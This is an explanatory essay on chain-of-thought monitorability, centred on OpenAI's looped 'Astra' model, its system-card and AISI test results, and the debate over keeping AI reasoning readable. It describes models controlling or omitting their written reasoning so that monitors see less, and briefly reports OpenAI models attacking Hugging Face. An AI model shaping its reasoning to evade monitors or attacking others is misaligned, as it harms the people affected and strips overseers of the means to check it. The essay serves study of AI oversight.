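The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* brought these questions to a wide audience two days before Astra's release. Hashim (2026) says in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the article relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, who described a technique called recurrent depth, or looping. Kahn (2026) adds in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* that OpenAI used it for only part of the network. Looping is appealing mostly because it gets more performance out of a model of a given size.

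Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Hashim notes that Pachocki didn't deny the recurrence. His point was that there is too little of it to replace written reasoning.

A factor of two is tiny next to the factor of 1,000 that a long chain of continuous thoughts would add. But ordinary models have hardly become deeper in recent years, and Redwood considers a doubling through looping equivalent to years of normal growth. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the figure. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post.

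Tests of the finished model are more informative than its depth. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability. In these tests, a second language model examines Astra's written reasoning, its actions or both, and answers a question about what Astra did. The score is higher when the second model catches bad cases and clears harmless ones.

When given only the reasoning, the monitor did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap comes from Astra writing less and leaving out evidence that the monitor needs. The gap mostly closes at greater lengths, though not in every test. Astra's actions were easier to judge than Sol's, but the monitor still generally did worse on Astra when it had access to everything.

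The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured two abilities that make written reasoning less reliable as evidence. A model's time horizon is the length of problem, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model solves with a 50% success rate.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in mathematics without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
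| Follows instructions about how its reasoning should look (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same ability in OpenAI's test, for 750–1,250 tokens of reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The first row concerns how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, and the other two concern its control over the chain of thought. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also shape it for other reasons, so its text is weaker evidence of what it is doing. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the mathematics problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9 minutes. AISI also didn't test whether Astra escapes monitoring in practice. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can conceal necessary reasoning inside unrelated text.

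OpenAI released Astra because it respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol, and because OpenAI regards monitoring as an extra layer of protection behind alignment. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour came from reading its chain of thought. That is a fair objection to those results, but it doesn't affect tests that looked only at what Astra did.

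### Does rising capability explain the decline?

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., December 2025) found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. A year later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from AISI's tests that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

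OpenAI thinks Astra's decline came mainly from the model becoming more capable. Its researcher Tomek Korbak gave this explanation and said architecture was not the cause, as reported in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. In the system card, OpenAI also writes that it is fairly confident it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it.

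Two months later it published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which separates the two abilities in the table. Lower perplexity in the base model, along with some architectural changes, improves reasoning without text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that on average the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers always want to lower it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

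OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for the link between perplexity and monitorability, and asks all leading developers to publish how the two are related in their own models.

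The main argument against this explanation is the size of the jump. *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates from the trend in general capability that the time horizon without written reasoning should have been five to nine minutes, so 30.9 minutes is three to six times the expected value. Contaminated test problems might account for some of the gap. The commentary also reports a reversal in the effect of training. In March 2026 OpenAI had found that control over the chain of thought rises with model size but quickly falls with more post-training. In Astra, this control rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI was still investigating why when it released the model.

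The disagreement is partly about two different abilities. OpenAI's confident denial in the system card concerns control over the chain of thought, which looping would not obviously affect. In its November study, OpenAI accepts that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, the ability that looping should affect most directly. Redwood says the cause is unclear but considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Capability probably explains a large part of the decline, but the evidence doesn't rule out that recurrent depth also contributed.

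If OpenAI is right, that is arguably worse, because a developer can leave out a loop, but none will choose a less capable base model for long. Limiting depth also becomes a weaker safeguard, because a better model does more with the same number of layers. Limits on depth are still useful, since adding layers between readable words makes the problem worse if each layer is becoming more powerful.

### Should developers keep reasoning readable?

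Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for readable reasoning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. They argue that the most severe risks require sophisticated planning, and that in an ordinary language model a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the written text. A model would therefore have to reason in writing to do the most dangerous things. They call this opportunity for monitoring fragile and urge developers to study how to preserve it.

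The argument still applies to Astra, since sufficiently hard tasks still seem to need text, but it covers fewer tasks. A task that took Sol a page of working may take Astra a line or nothing, and some harmful actions need very little planning. The argument is strongest for long projects, where there is some evidence for it. When OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways for investigators to reconstruct what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn.

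Several of Kahn's experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If one company loops its model a little and gains an advantage, others may loop theirs more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". Pachocki is in an awkward position because he co-wrote the 2025 paper. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and that under the EU's code of practice such a report becomes a filing to the AI Office. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes the legal argument that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

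OpenAI has promised not to accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in new situations. As Gizmodo notes, the company didn't explain how it would define that limit. A maximum depth would at least give outsiders a number to debate before training begins. The rule would also need a limit on what the finished model can do without text, to cover gains from better base models.

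One can also argue that latent reasoning could be as good for alignment as written reasoning, or better. Someone who reads a sensible chain of thought may trust it more than it deserves and not check further. Supervisors can't make this mistake with vectors, because they can't read them and have to find out by experiment what each state does. The argument is stronger than it was in 2025 because Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning.

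However, a model that reasons in text also has activations, which a supervisor can probe, edit and compare with the text. Giving up the text therefore removes one source of evidence without adding another. Misplaced trust in the text is a reason to check it more carefully rather than abandon it.

A better argument is that a model may find its activations harder to control than its words, because it learns to write for readers throughout training but is not trained to arrange its activations for inspection. This may be true at first, but further training can change it, as it did when Cundy and Gleave trained with a weak lie detector. Developers who relied only on probes would also be tempted to train on them.

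Interpretability could still improve enough to change what people can require. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied DiffusionGemma, a diffusion language model that refines hidden vectors alongside its text, and argue that they can often understand what the vectors encode. Redwood welcomes such work but doubts that it can fully replace a chain of thought, and expects it to become less effective as models grow. Nobody has tested this prediction at the scale of Astra.

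For now the case for reasoning in text is stronger, mainly because supervisors can use every method that they could use on vectors and can also read the steps. Evidence against it could come from comparing two equally capable models, one reasoning in text and the other in vectors, with a supervisor free to use any method on either. The comparison could follow the form of OpenAI's existing tests, in which experimenters change something in the model's situation and the supervisor has to work out whether the change affected the answer.
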